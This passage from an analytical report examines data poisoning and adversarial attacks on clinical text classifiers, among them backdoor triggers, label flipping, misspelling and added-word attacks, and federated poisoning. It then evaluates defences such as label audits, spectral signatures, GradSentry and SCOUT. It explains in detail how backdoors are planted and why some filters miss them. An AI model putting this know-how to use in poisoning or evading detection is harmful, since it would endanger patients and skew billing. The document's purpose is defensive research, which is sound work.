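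Size explains part of the difference between models. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted over 45% of false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted fewer than 25%. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, a commentary reposted from *The Lancet*, notes that models fine-tuned for medicine did consistently worse than general ones.

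The researchers conclude that a claim's wording affects whether these models accept it more than its truth does. The comparison between discharge summaries and Reddit posts only weakly supports this, because the claims were different. The Reddit posts contained well-known rumours, whereas physicians invented the false recommendations and placed each one in an otherwise genuine summary. The models accepted few of the false claims in the short clinical scenarios, which were also realistic and medical, so clinical language alone cannot account for the 46.1%. The length of the summaries, or the accurate text around each false recommendation, may have made the recommendation harder to detect.

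This study measured whether models accepted false content, not whether they misclassified documents. Advice to drink milk should not change a billing code, but a false diagnosis might, and the study did not test that. However, the models missed nearly half of the false recommendations in discharge summaries even though the basic prompt asked them to look for incorrect or fabricated information. A classifier's instructions would normally ask only for a category, so they would not prompt the model to check for false content.

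### Added and misspelled words

An attacker can evade the classifier using ordinary words, without adding an instruction or a false statement to the document. The edit does not change the model's weights and affects only that document, but the same edit may work again on the next document until the hospital changes the model or its text processing.

Raja and Tuwani (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment*, tried this with typing errors. They trained a convolutional neural network, an older design that looks for patterns in short runs of adjacent words, to predict the 50 most common diagnosis and procedure codes in MIMIC-III discharge summaries. They measured the share of the model's five highest-ranked codes that were correct.

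The attack calculated which word had the most influence on the model's error, tried every simple misspelling of it, and kept the most damaging one before moving on to another word. On average, 62% of the top five codes were correct before the attack, 54.9% after ten misspellings, and 37.7% after thirty. The summaries averaged about 1,400 words or other tokens, so thirty misspellings changed just over 2% of the text.

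This worked partly because Raja and Tuwani had replaced every word that appeared fewer than three times with a single marker for unknown words before training. A misspelled "tracheostomy" was probably too rare to be in the vocabulary, so the model would have received only the marker in its place. Misspelling thirty randomly chosen words lowered the score only to 56.7%, even though the attack still picked the most damaging misspelling of each. Ordinary typing errors would probably do less harm. The stronger attack required access to the model's internal calculations and the correct codes, which few outsiders would have.

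A later attack, published in the journal *Electronics*, needed much less knowledge. In *Towards Adversarial Attacks for Clinical Document Classification*, Fatehi, Alasad and Alawad (2023) attacked a convolutional network that sorted pathology reports from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of cancer data, into 25 cancer types. They added the name of one cancer type to every report in the test set. The model classified 96.2% of the unaltered reports correctly, and the table gives its accuracy after the change.

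| Added word | Position | 1 copy | 3 copies | 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "breast" | End of report | 80.0% | 23.4% | 14.9% |
| "breast" | Random places | 80.7% | 71.9% | 40.5% |
| "sarcoma" | End of report | 95.2% | 75.9% | 61.6% |
| "lymphoma" | End of report | 95.2% | 79.3% | 68.2% |

Three copies of "breast" in a row did far more damage than three copies scattered through the report. Five in a row had exactly the same effect as twenty, as one would expect from a network that reads up to five words at a time and keeps only the strongest match for each pattern. The model had presumably learned that "breast" is good evidence for breast cancer, because genuine reports on breast tumours often contain the word. The word then worked much like a backdoor trigger, although nobody had planted it. An attacker who only wants to change the category of their own document can use such a weakness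 without any poisoning.

Fatehi and colleagues prevented the attack by removing the names of the cancer types from the text. Accuracy on unaltered reports fell by less than one percentage point, to 95.4%, and adding these names no longer lowered it. The defence was bound to work against those names because they never reached the model, but an adaptive attacker could look for other words typical of one cancer type.

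Current language models split an unfamiliar word into pieces instead of discarding it, so a misspelling need not remove the word entirely, but edits to the text can still cause mistakes. In *DecisionRobust*, all 24 models that were not used to select the attacks made errors on the altered inputs. *FlipJev* describes an automated search for endings that reverse Jev's correct, confident decisions when added to many different texts. The search needs no access to the model's internal calculations, and it found such endings even though common injections had failed on Jev. The paper's tasks include classifying patents and analysing legal cases, but it names none that use clinical notes.

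## Why clinical documentation is a sensitive target

Most of the attacks described so far need someone who can write text, assign labels or submit documents. In a hospital, many people do this as part of their job, and the category a document receives can determine a payment or a patient's place in a queue. Hospital records also have features that make false entries hard to find, although the evidence is stronger for some of these features than others.

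### Many authors and copied text

Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed all 104 million electronic notes that staff at the US hospital group Penn Medicine wrote about almost two million adult patients between 2015 and 2020. Doctors, nurses, therapists, social workers and front-desk staff all wrote notes, so a hospital can't protect its notes by letting only a few trusted people write them.

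Fewer people assign codes, but each handles many documents. Falis (2025) reports in *Addressing Concept Sparsity in Medical Text with Medical Ontologies* that a department of 25 to 30 coders in Scotland's National Health Service codes about 20,000 documents a month. That is around 700 per coder, or more than 8,000 a year. To falsify 150 labels, the number in the earlier example of one-sided flipping, a coder would have to alter less than 2% of a year's work.

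Staff also copy text from older notes. Steinkamp and colleagues counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. By this measure, 50.1% of the text was duplicated, and the share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Nearly half of the duplicated text (45.9%) came from a note by a different author. Some of it probably reflects shared templates, and these figures all come from one hospital group. The amount of copying found also depends on how it is defined. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* cites a study of US veterans' records that looked for runs of at least 40 matching words and found copied text in only 9% of progress notes.

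Copying text between notes can carry a false statement or a trigger into notes written by honest authors. Steinkamp and colleagues warn that copies of an error can become too numerous to correct. As with accidental triggers, the effect on a backdoor depends on the labels of the notes that contain the copies. Copies of the trigger weaken the backdoor when they appear in notes that staff correctly label as urgent. If the attacker placed the trigger in the routine notes of patients with stable conditions, most copies will land in other routine notes and strengthen the backdoor. Both effects follow from how classifiers learn, but they need testing on real notes.

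An odd trigger may go unnoticed among clinical abbreviations, as the examples of "CF" and "CK-MB" suggested. There is little evidence for this, because BadCLM and similar experiments measured how models reacted to a trigger and did not test whether a clinician would notice it.

### Rare classes and late corrections

Most diagnosis codes have few examples. *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows* (Gan, Rybinski and colleagues, 2025) found that the 50 most common codes in MIMIC-III make up only 33.92% of code assignments. Only 20.48% of hospital stays had all their codes among the 800 most common.

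An attacker can poison a rare class by changing only a few labels. In a class with 20 notes, relabelling half takes ten flips. Coding models also struggle with rare codes even without an attack, so a missed one raises little suspicion. The categories that matter most for safety are often small, as deaths were in the BadCLM data, although common conditions such as high blood pressure can also kill.

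People who review the output may catch a planted error. Gan and colleagues report that none of six leading coding models produced exactly the right set of codes for more than 1.1% of stays, so a coder who checks the model's suggestions has to correct the codes for nearly every stay. The coder may remove a false code while making these corrections, but with so many errors, one more wrong suggestion looks normal.

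Some labels take a long time to arrive. Falis mentions backlogs in which cases wait several months, and sometimes over a year, for a coder. Finding out that a code was wrong can take years longer, as the malnutrition audit below shows, and a hospital may never learn that a diagnosis code was too severe. Other labels are available sooner, such as whether a patient died in the hospital, which is known at discharge.

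Falis notes that other people use the same codes for payment, health statistics, performance comparisons, and selecting patients for research. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health services also used codes to find and contact people at high risk. Researchers who build coding models depend heavily on MIMIC because its latest version covers 331,675 admissions, while two other public collections that Gan and colleagues name have about 1,000 each. A systematic error in the MIMIC labels could therefore affect many models.

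### From a malnutrition note to a payment

US hospitals use the diagnosis codes on a patient's record to assign each stay to a diagnosis-related group, which has a fixed payment rate based on the usual cost of treating such patients. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has 768 of these groups from October 2026, according to HFMA's *Healthcare Reimbursement*.

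The US health department's Office of Inspector General describes one such stay in its audit *Hospitals Overbilled Medicare $1 Billion by Incorrectly Assigning Severe Malnutrition Diagnosis Codes* (2020). The patient had lost 7.5% of their body weight in a month, with mild loss of fat and muscle. The doctor diagnosed moderate malnutrition and ordered feeding through a vein, but the hospital listed severe malnutrition on its claim. Medicare counts severe malnutrition as a major complication, which can move a stay into a better-paid group. It overpaid the hospital by $3,971. In another case, where the doctor had recorded non-severe malnutrition, Medicare overpaid by $10,734.

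A classifier poisoned to output the severe code for moderate cases would cause the same kind of overpayment on every affected stay, unless a coder objected. The hospital would gain at the public insurer's expense, although it might later have to repay the money. An insurer would gain from the opposite error, where severe cases are coded as milder ones. Either error leaves a wrong diagnosis in the patient's record, and other staff may copy it into later notes.

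The auditors drew 200 claims at random from 224,175 that listed severe malnutrition and would have fallen into a different payment group without that diagnosis. Only 27 of the 200 were correct. Another nine had the wrong code but were paid correctly, and the remaining 164 led to net overpayments of $914,128, or about $5,600 per claim. The error rate is high partly because the auditors looked only at claims where the code affected payment. Medicare's managers pointed out that the estimated $1 billion in total overpayments was less than 0.5% of what they paid for inpatient care in that period.

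A coding model trained on those 200 claims would have learned from 173 wrong labels. The patients left hospital between October 2015 and September 2017, but the audit didn't appear until July 2020. A hospital that retrained its model every year would have used the wrong codes at least twice by then.

The audit does not establish that anyone intended to cheat. The Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, a January 2026 press release, describes allegations of intent. It concerns private health plans that Medicare pays a monthly sum for each member, with more for sicker members. The government alleged that between 2009 and 2018 Kaiser searched patients' histories for diagnoses it had not yet submitted, then pressed doctors to add them to the notes, often months after the visit, and tied bonuses to targets for added diagnoses.

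Kaiser settled without any finding of liability. In a statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Kaiser Permanente to pay $556M to settle Medicare Advantage fraud claims*, it described the case as a dispute over how to interpret documentation requirements. A diagnosis added to a note can be worth money to both an organisation and its staff, so the case is evidence of a motive for poisoning a classifier, though not of any attempt to do so.

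### From a referral letter to a place in the queue

Suppose a family doctor refers a 58-year-old woman whose chest feels tight when she climbs stairs. The letter mentions that she thinks it is stress. The hospital's classifier marks each letter as urgent, which means an appointment within two weeks, or routine, which means a three-month wait. With the numbers from the earlier example of one-sided flipping, a clean model scores the letter at 65% and she gets an early appointment, while a poisoned model scores it at about 46% and she waits three months.

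A health insurer can reclaim an overpayment years later, but nobody can reverse the effects of a delayed diagnosis. A patient with heart disease, for example, may have a heart attack before anyone examines her.

It is less clear who would gain. Abtahi suggests insurers that want to pay fewer claims, competitors that want to damage a rival, and groups hostile to certain patients. None of these motives is as well documented as the billing cases. The opposite error has a more obvious beneficiary, because a patient who gets their own letter marked as urgent is seen sooner. Other patients wait longer. If a clinic has 20 urgent appointments a week, five letters falsely marked as urgent use up a quarter of them.

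The type of attack also affects whether a person gets to correct the error. In a system like the Canadian one, where people review low-confidence cases, someone would probably read this letter because 46% is close to the threshold. A backdoor could make the model classify the letter as routine with high confidence, so it would not go to a reviewer.

### Eight hypothetical attacks

Abtahi's paper, which drew its poison counts from 41 published studies, also describes eight attacks on health-care AI. The attackers are mostly insiders who can add or change data in their normal work but cannot access the model's code or the training system. These insiders include radiology technicians, pathology staff, people who maintain electronic records, data analysts and research coordinators. The table gives Abtahi's estimates of how long each attack would go unnoticed and his confidence in each scenario.

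| Hypothetical attack | Attacker | Estimated time to detection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An X-ray model misses pneumonia in some groups | Insider with access to the image archive | 6–12 months | Medium |
| A language model favours certain drugs | Insider who can submit feedback on its answers | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Scheduling software favours some surgeons or facilities | Insider with system access | 3–6 months | Medium |
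| A jointly trained pathology model misses rare cancers | One compromised hospital | Over a year | Medium |
| Recruited patients tell scripted stories to an AI scribe | Organised group | Over a year, or never | Low |
| Organ allocation favours some centres or groups | Insider at the allocation network | 3–5 years | Low |
| Crisis triage disadvantages some groups | Insider with access to old crisis records | Over a year | Low |
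| A supplier's medical model contains a backdoor | State, supplier's employee or competitor | Over a year | Medium |

"Medium" means that studies in related fields support the scenario, and "low" means that Abtahi extrapolated with significant uncertainty. An earlier version, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2025), presented the same eight scenarios without confidence ratings, so its readers could easily assume that all eight were equally well supported.

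The detection times are expert estimates because there were no real attacks to time. The abstract gives 6 to 12 months as the common range, but only two of the eight scenarios have that estimate and five exceed it. A hospital shouldn't use these figures to decide how long to keep old training sets or how often to audit its labels.

In the triage scenario, an insider alters 300 to 500 records from a past crisis so that a model underestimates certain patients' chances of survival. During the next ventilator shortage, the model gives those patients lower priority, and overworked staff have no time to audit it. A crisis would plausibly delay detection, but the paper reports no experiment with a triage model that could show whether 300 to 500 records are enough.

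### Recruited patients and the AI scribe

An AI scribe is software that turns a conversation between doctor and patient into a clinical note. In Abtahi's scenario, an organised group pays 200 to 500 people between $100 and $400 each to book appointments across a health system over 12 to 18 months. These recruits describe unusual heart symptoms, play them down as "probably just stress" and use a set phrase such as "started after changing my diet". The scribe records this as genuine patient history. When the health system retrains its models, these visits make up less than 0.1% of the data but teach the models to underrate heart disease in patients who talk the same way.

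Abtahi rates this scenario as low confidence and notes that it has no precedent. Its labeling step is more realistic than it may seem, because the attackers never need to falsify a label. Most of the recruits have healthy hearts, and a doctor who examines them will correctly record that. The scheme is in effect a clean-label attack that outsiders can carry out.

Other parts are weak. Kirci and Gursoy's clean-label attacks worked less than half of the time on average when the attacker could not choose the best documents, even though they poisoned a much larger share of the data. The set phrase is also not rare. Real heart patients sometimes blame their diet or stress, and each of these cases weakens the association the attacker wants the model to learn. Penn Medicine had 337,712 emergency visits in 2021. If one in a thousand of those visits involved a patient with a heart problem who blamed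 their diet, that would be nearly 340 honest examples. The scribe might also reword the phrase, which would weaken the association further.

Hundreds of paid participants would also have to keep the secret. Abtahi argues that fraud checks might fail because the visits are real and the bills are accurate. That seems doubtful in the US, where an insurer would be paying doctors to examine invented symptoms. The low confidence rating looks right.

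### Training shared between hospitals

Federated learning lets several hospitals train one classifier without pooling their notes. In each round, a coordinator sends the current model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it on its own notes and returns only the changes to the model's weights, which the coordinator then averages.

With 50 hospitals of equal weight, each hospital's changes count for one fiftieth of the average, so if someone poisons one hospital's notes, the other 49 dilute the effect. But an attacker who controls the software that returns the changes can cancel the dilution by multiplying that hospital's changes by 50, which is model poisoning as Fendley and colleagues define it.

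The coordinator can reject unusual changes, but Abtahi cites research in which attackers kept their changes within the normal range. A strict filter may also discard legitimate changes, such as the unusual ones sent by a hospital that treats most of the patients with a rare cancer.

Abtahi gives an example in which one of 50 hospitals contributes 20,000 samples, 250 of them poisoned. If all the hospitals contribute equally, the poison rate is 0.025% overall but 1.25% at that hospital. The hospital therefore has a much better chance of finding the poison than the coordinator, who also cannot read the notes. This is little help if the attackers run the hospital's part of the training.

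The experimental support is weaker than the paper suggests. For jointly fine-tuned language models, Abtahi's table lists a success rate of at least 60% with 250 poisoned samples and one malicious participant. The table cites Wan and colleagues, whose T5 experiment did not involve federated learning. The image-classifier experiments described earlier are better evidence that one group of participants can lower a shared model's recall on a chosen class, but they did not use text.

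Hospitals that don't train models together can also share a weakness if they buy the same pretrained medical model. A backdoor in that model could reach all of them, and Abtahi estimates that a single compromised supplier might affect 50 to 200 institutions.

### Does privacy law help the attacker?

Finding an organised attack may require comparing many patients' records. Some researchers argue that privacy laws, specifically the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), hinder such comparisons.

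Abtahi and colleagues have varied in how strongly they claim that privacy law limits detection of the scribe attack. In November 2025, they wrote that privacy rules "prevent" the pattern analysis needed to detect it. The journal version of January 2026 describes "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". A few days later, *Veneno digital*, a Spanish newspaper article by Vega Barbas, Abtahi and colleagues (2026), returned to the stronger claim that the law restricts precisely this kind of analysis.

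The journal version is closest to what the laws provide. HIPAA lets a hospital use its own records for "health care operations", which include auditing and fraud detection, without asking each patient. Abtahi lists ethics board approval among the conditions, but that mainly concerns research.

The GDPR allows the processing of health data only on certain grounds, such as explicit consent. Abtahi also cites the provisions on legitimate interests and public health. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks, so a public hospital may need another basis, and the public-health ground needs support in EU or national law. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. Flagging suspicious notes for someone to read before retraining would not normally count as one.

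Abtahi also argues that anti-discrimination law and medical ethics limit what a hospital can do about "suspicious" patients. Refusing to treat someone because of a statistical pattern would be hard to defend, but leaving their note out of a training set is a much smaller step because it does not change their care.

Practice in the US also suggests that large-scale analysis is possible. Steinkamp and colleagues searched 104 million notes with their ethics board's approval and without asking each patient for consent. If the government's allegations are correct, Kaiser spent years searching patients' histories for unbilled diagnoses. Both cases involve the kind of access to records that routine security monitoring would need, though neither is an example of such monitoring. Abtahi reports that most institutions avoid large-scale searches for anomalies because they fear breaking the rules, which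 suggests that caution holds them back as much as the law does.

The argument is stronger for attacks spread over several hospitals. Each hospital may have only a handful of false records, and comparing records across hospitals requires sharing data, often after removing identifiers or signing data-use agreements. Federated learning adds a technical obstacle because it is designed to keep notes inside each hospital.

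### No confirmed incidents

No confirmed poisoning of a clinical document classifier appears to have become public by December 2026. The AI incidents that hospitals reported that autumn involved mishandled patient data. *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI* (Diaz, 2026) describes a disclosure of patient data. *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak, 2026) reports that Weill Cornell Medicine discovered improper use of patient information in September. Neither report describes an attempt to change how a model behaves.

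Such attacks may be rare, or they may happen without anyone noticing. A backdoored model can pass ordinary tests, and flipped labels can look like coding errors. Hospitals have also had few places to report a suspicious output. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors only in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Even then, a report would usually describe a wrong category, and someone would have to investigate the training data to find the cause.

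Poisoning for profit is probably rare, because an insider can enter the wrong code on a claim instead. That change takes effect at once, and the insider knows which claim it affects. Poisoning a classifier may take hundreds of false records, a round of retraining and a reviewer who accepts the wrong output. The Kaiser allegations fit this pattern, since they concern pressure on doctors to change records, not a poisoned model.

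Poisoning makes more sense for someone who wants to influence records they can't edit or affect thousands of documents at once. A supplier's employee or a hostile state is more likely to have these aims than a medical coder, and either would also leave fewer traces inside the hospital. The lack of known cases is therefore stronger evidence against billing fraud than against sabotage.

Direct fraud can still damage a classifier. A hospital that submitted 150 false codes would gain about $836,000 at the average overpayment in the malnutrition audit, without using a model. If the hospital later trained a classifier on those claims, the classifier would learn the false codes just as it would after a deliberate attack. This isn't data poisoning, because nobody meant to change the classifier.

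## Finding poisoned documents before training

Before it trains a classifier, a hospital can search its archive for false records, whether they came from sabotage, billing fraud or a coder's mistake. The search works only if poisoned documents differ measurably from the rest. Software can look for labels that conflict with the text, text that repeats too often, documents with an unusual representation inside a model, or words with too much influence on one class, though legitimate records can also have any of these features.

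### Labels that conflict with predictions

A label audit compares each recorded label with the prediction of a model that did not train on that document. To get these predictions, the hospital splits its notes into five parts, for example, trains a model on four of them and uses it to predict the labels in the fifth. It repeats this until every note has a prediction. This is called cross-validation. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes the method behind cleanlab, a free software package for label audits.

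The software then sets each class's threshold to the average probability that the model gives that class on notes labelled with it. If notes labelled "urgent" get an average probability of 0.7 for that class, the threshold is 0.7. A note labelled "routine" is then suspect if its probability of being urgent is 0.8, but not if it is 0.6. Separate thresholds help with rare classes, to which models often give low probabilities.

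The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. An attacker who relabels 24 of the 40 urgent notes about one drug as routine breaks this assumption. In each round of cross-validation, about 60% of these notes in the training data are labeled routine, so the model gives the held-out ones a probability of about 0.4 of being urgent. That is below the threshold, so the audit doesn't flag any of the 24 false labels.

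Backdoors cause the same problem. If an archive contains 100 poisoned notes, each round of cross-validation trains on about 80 of them. A model that learns the trigger from those 80 will predict "routine" for the other 20, which matches their false labels. This makes cross-validation better at finding scattered mistakes than organised attacks.

Jin and colleagues avoid this by starting with a model trained without the suspect labels. It learns from the documents and either the class names or a few typical words for each class, such as "good" for positive reviews. Suppose this model is 80% accurate on a two-class task and 5% of the documents are poisoned. Its predictions match the recorded labels for 77% of the documents, and only 1.3% of these are poisoned. Of the other 23%, about 17% are poisoned. Further rounds of training recover some of the clean documents from this group.

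On film reviews and news articles, the filter reduced attack success rates from over 90% to between 5% and 20% when it used the better of the two starting models. The rates for models trained on clean data were 3% to 17%, so the backdoor had little remaining effect. However, the filter kept only 76% to 84% of the training documents, and it tends to discard clean documents that are hard to classify.

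Removing most of the poison may not be enough. On news articles with an added sentence as the trigger, the weaker starting model reduced the poison rate from 5% to 0.27%. With 120,000 articles at the start, that left about 255 poisoned ones, and the backdoor still worked 88.7% of the time. The better starting model left about 74, and the backdoor worked 4.8% of the time.

Audits of clinical text also find many honest errors. In *Extracting patient lifestyle characteristics from Dutch clinical text with BERT models*, software had labelled notes by searching for keywords. The researchers read the 50 texts with the strongest conflicts between label and prediction, and found that the labels were correct only 53% of the time.

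Reviewers judge more independently if they cannot see the recorded label. In *Machine Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence Using Counterfactual Explanations*, a paper on posture data, two experts relabelled each flagged case without seeing the original label, and a third settled disagreements.

### Copied text and sudden bursts

An attacker who produces hundreds of documents from one template leaves near-duplicates. Software can find them by breaking each document into overlapping runs of ten words and counting the runs that two documents share. This method detects copied notes but not a short trigger, because two 1,400-word summaries that share only a fifteen-word sentence have six runs in common out of almost 1,400.

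Counting how often each run of words occurs across the archive would find the planted sentence, but it would also find every standard template. Half of the text in patients' notes at Penn Medicine was duplicated, so such a search there would return mostly legitimate copying.

A hospital can also look for unusual numbers of suspect labels from one person or in one month, if it records who entered each label and when. Suppose a coder handles 700 documents a month and a label audit normally flags 5% of them, or 35, give or take about six. If the coder falsifies 30 labels in a month and the audit catches them all, it would flag about 65, which would stand out. A coder who falsifies three a month would have about 38 labels flagged, which looks normal, but would need more than four years to falsify 150.

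Ordinary events such as a flu outbreak or a new form also cause bursts of similar documents. Attackers can avoid causing a burst by working slowly, as in Abtahi's scenario, where recruited patients spread their visits over 12 to 18 months.

### Clusters in the model's internal representations

A neural network converts each document into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and computes the class scores from that list. A backdoored model labels a genuine routine note "routine" because of its content, but it gives a poisoned urgent note the same label because of the trigger. Their representations may therefore form separate groups. To look for these groups, the hospital trains a trial model on the suspect data and examines the representations of the documents in each class.

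In 2018, Tran, Li and Madry introduced spectral signatures, a method for detecting poisoned documents. It finds the direction v along which the representations in a class vary most, then gives each document the score ((a − ā)·v)², where a is the document's representation and ā is the average for its class. Documents with high scores are suspect. Activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues described the same year, splits each class into two groups of similar representations and treats the smaller group as suspect.

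Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested both methods on chest X-rays and everyday photographs with a small white square as the trigger. Because the clustering algorithm splits even a clean class in two, Tamang's version flags the smaller group only if it makes up at most 35% of the class. On X-rays, it caught an average of at least 99.5% of the poisoned images at every poison rate and raised no false alarms on clean data.

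On photographs with 10% of the training set poisoned, clustering caught none of the poisoned images and the spectral scores were barely better than chance, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time. The poisoned share of a target class is p/(q + p), where q is the class's original share of the dataset and p is the poison rate. With ten equal classes, q is 10%, so half of the target class was poisoned, well above the 35% limit. Tamang considers this a plausible explanation for why clustering failed but did not check how the algorithm had split the class.

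He does not explain why the spectral scores failed, but the formula suggests a reason. Suppose the clean and poisoned groups are a distance d apart along v, and a share e of the class is poisoned. The class average is then a distance ed from the centre of the clean group and (1 − e)d from the centre of the poisoned group. Poisoned documents therefore have much higher scores when e is small, but when e is one half, the two groups are equally far from the average and the score cannot separate them.

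This is a serious weakness for rare diagnosis codes. If a code has 20 honest notes, an attacker can add 11 poisoned ones and bring the poisoned share to 35.5%, just over the limit. In common classes, the poisoned share may instead be too small. Adding 250 poisoned notes to 95,000 routine ones gives a share of 0.26%, while the smallest share in Tamang's tests was nearly 4%. The main split in such a large class might be between surgical and medical patients instead of between poisoned and honest notes.

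Natural differences between clean documents may also cause false alarms. On clean photographs, clustering flagged nothing in three training runs but 3.0% and 3.5% of the images in two others, and Tamang does not know why.

Poisoned samples can be harder to tell from clean ones when the trigger is an ordinary word. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026) describes a test on fashion images with text, using the word "tank" as the trigger. A filter based on the distance between representations could not separate poisoned samples from clean ones because their scores largely overlapped.

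### A 2026 comparison on text

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three filters on four question-and-answer datasets, with 10% of the examples poisoned. The attacks added a malicious link to the answer. CUBE, which clusters internal representations, caught 98% to 100% of the poisoned examples but also removed many clean ones. GraCeFul, which clusters gradients (the changes to the model's weights that would reduce the loss on each example), caught 89% to 100%.

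Their own filter, GradSentry, caught every poisoned example. It calculates how evenly the gradient of the model's output layer is spread over 16 directions. If pⱼ is the share in direction j, the score is −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16, which is 0 when one direction dominates and 1 when all are equal. Poisoned examples tended to score higher.

The researchers also ran the filters on entirely clean data. On average, CUBE kept 73% of the examples, GraCeFul 79% and GradSentry 97%. GradSentry's share ranged from 89% on one dataset to 99.94% on two others, so false alarms depend heavily on the data.

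GradSentry would not work unchanged on a BERT-type classifier. In a model that generates text, the output layer's gradient is a sum with one term for each token, so it can span many directions. A classifier that produces one set of scores per document has only one term, so its gradient has only one direction. GradSentry's score would therefore be 0 for every document, poisoned or clean.

### SCOUT and words with too much influence

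Software can search for triggers by looking for words strongly linked to one label. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) cites a filter by Yan and colleagues (2023) that does this by correlation. Afane and colleagues propose SCOUT, which instead measures how much each word affects a model's output.

SCOUT first trains a temporary classifier, called a probe model, on a subset of the data with equal numbers of documents from each class. It then removes one word at a time from every document labelled with the target class and records how far the probe's score for that class drops. If a note's score for "routine" is 4.0 with the string "cf" and 0.5 without it, the influence of "cf" in that note is 3.5.

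The program averages each word's influence over all the target-class documents that contain it. Averaging reduces the weight of an accidental effect in one document, but a trigger keeps a high average because it has a large effect in many. SCOUT treats words whose average is above a chosen percentile as suspected triggers and deletes every target-class document that contains one. It then discards the probe and trains the final classifier on the remaining documents.

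The table shows the results for the six attacks on classifiers, with ranges across models and datasets.

| Trigger | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, SCOUT | Clean accuracy, SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare letter strings | 91–100% | 3–24% | 90–94% |
| An added sentence | 89–100% | 0–27% | 89–94% |
| A fixed sentence structure | 55–99% | 9–56% | 65–79% |
| Biblical style | 96–99% | 42–67% | 89–93% |
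| The name of an invented app | 95–100% | 25–44% | 89–92% |
| The word "fever" | 69–96% | 25–31% | 79–94% |

Clean accuracy never fell more than 2.3 points below that of the undefended model. SCOUT worked best against inserted words and sentences. It was weaker against Biblical style, as one would expect, because removing one word leaves the style of the text intact.

With "fever" as the trigger, SCOUT beat four other defences on two of the three models. On the third, the small RoBERTa, two of the others did slightly better. The attack still succeeded 24.6% of the time against one of these, which looks for abnormal changes in how the model represents each word, compared with 28.4% against SCOUT.

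These figures describe the final classifier. Afane and colleagues do not report what share of the poisoned documents SCOUT found or how many clean ones it deleted. Deleting too many clean documents can also lower the attack success rate, because a model trained on few examples of hypertension will rarely predict it, whether or not the text contains "fever". This would barely change overall accuracy. If the dataset's 22 diagnoses were equally common, getting every hypertension case wrong would lower it by about 4.5 percentage points. Recall on hypertension would show whether the model still recognizes the diagnosis, but the paper does not report it.

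SCOUT added 19% to 32% to the training time, 24% on average, but the models were small and the texts had at most 128 tokens. The probe must process a document again for every word it removes, so a 1,400-word summary needs about eleven times as many extra passes as a 128-word one. For documents of that length, SCOUT would probably increase the training time by a much larger percentage.

### Using SCOUT on clinical text

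SCOUT's algorithm takes the target class as given, but a hospital does not know which class an attacker has chosen. The hospital could run SCOUT on every class in turn, but this would take longer and delete documents from every class. *BadLLM-TG* (2026), another defence for text classifiers, more realistically assumes that the defender knows neither the trigger nor the target class.

Some of those deletions would be unavoidable, because a percentile cut-off always selects some words, even in clean data. With 5,000 different words in a class and a cut-off at the 99th percentile, SCOUT would treat 50 words as triggers. If each appeared independently in 1% of the documents, SCOUT would delete about 39% of the class.

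In clinical text, many of the words that most influence a classifier are real evidence of the diagnosis. In the pathology experiment by Fatehi and colleagues, adding three copies of "breast" made the classifier misclassify most reports. If SCOUT searched for triggers in the breast cancer class, "breast" would probably rank near the top, and the program would delete almost every genuine report on breast cancer. The risk is even greater for a rare disease, because if all 20 of its notes contain the disease's name, flagging that one word could remove the whole class.

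Giving clinicians the list of suspected words before deleting anything would be safer. They could approve "breast" as evidence of breast cancer and question "fever" as evidence of hypertension. Reading 50 words takes far less time than reading thousands of documents.

### What false alarms cost

Poisoned documents may be so rare that even an accurate detector flags mostly clean ones. Suppose 250 of 100,000 documents are poisoned, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of clean documents. It flags 225 poisoned documents and about 4,988 clean ones, so only about 4% of the flagged documents are poisoned.

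If each flagged document takes 8 minutes 35 seconds to check, as at Salford Royal Hospital, reviewing them all takes 746 hours, or nearly 19 weeks of full-time work. Having two people check each document doubles that. The false-alarm rates in the table come from Zhao and colleagues' results on clean data, while the number of poisoned documents and the 90% detection rate stay the same throughout.

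| Share of clean documents flagged | Basis | False alarms | Poisoned share of flagged documents | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26.6% | CUBE, average | 26,553 | 0.8% | 3,831 hours |
| 5% | Assumption | 4,988 | 4.3% | 746 hours |
| 2.8% | GradSentry, average | 2,823 | 7.4% | 436 hours |
| 0.06% | GradSentry, best datasets | 60 | 79% | 41 hours |

Reviewers will also miss some poisoned documents. Yang, Zheng and colleagues asked two doctoral students in medicine to find altered texts in a pool of 200. Their average F1 score was 0.49 when 20 texts were altered and 0.09 when two were. Coders with access to the full patient record might do better. But if reviewers recognised half of the 225 poisoned documents that the detector caught in the example, about 138 would remain in the training set, including the 25 it missed. That could be enough for a backdoor, since Dai and Chen needed only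 100.

Automatic deletion would leave just those 25 and remove about 5% of the clean documents. This may be better than months of review when the backdoor is in a large class, but it is riskier when the false alarms cluster in a rare class. A hospital could therefore delete flagged documents automatically from common classes and have reviewers check those from rare ones.

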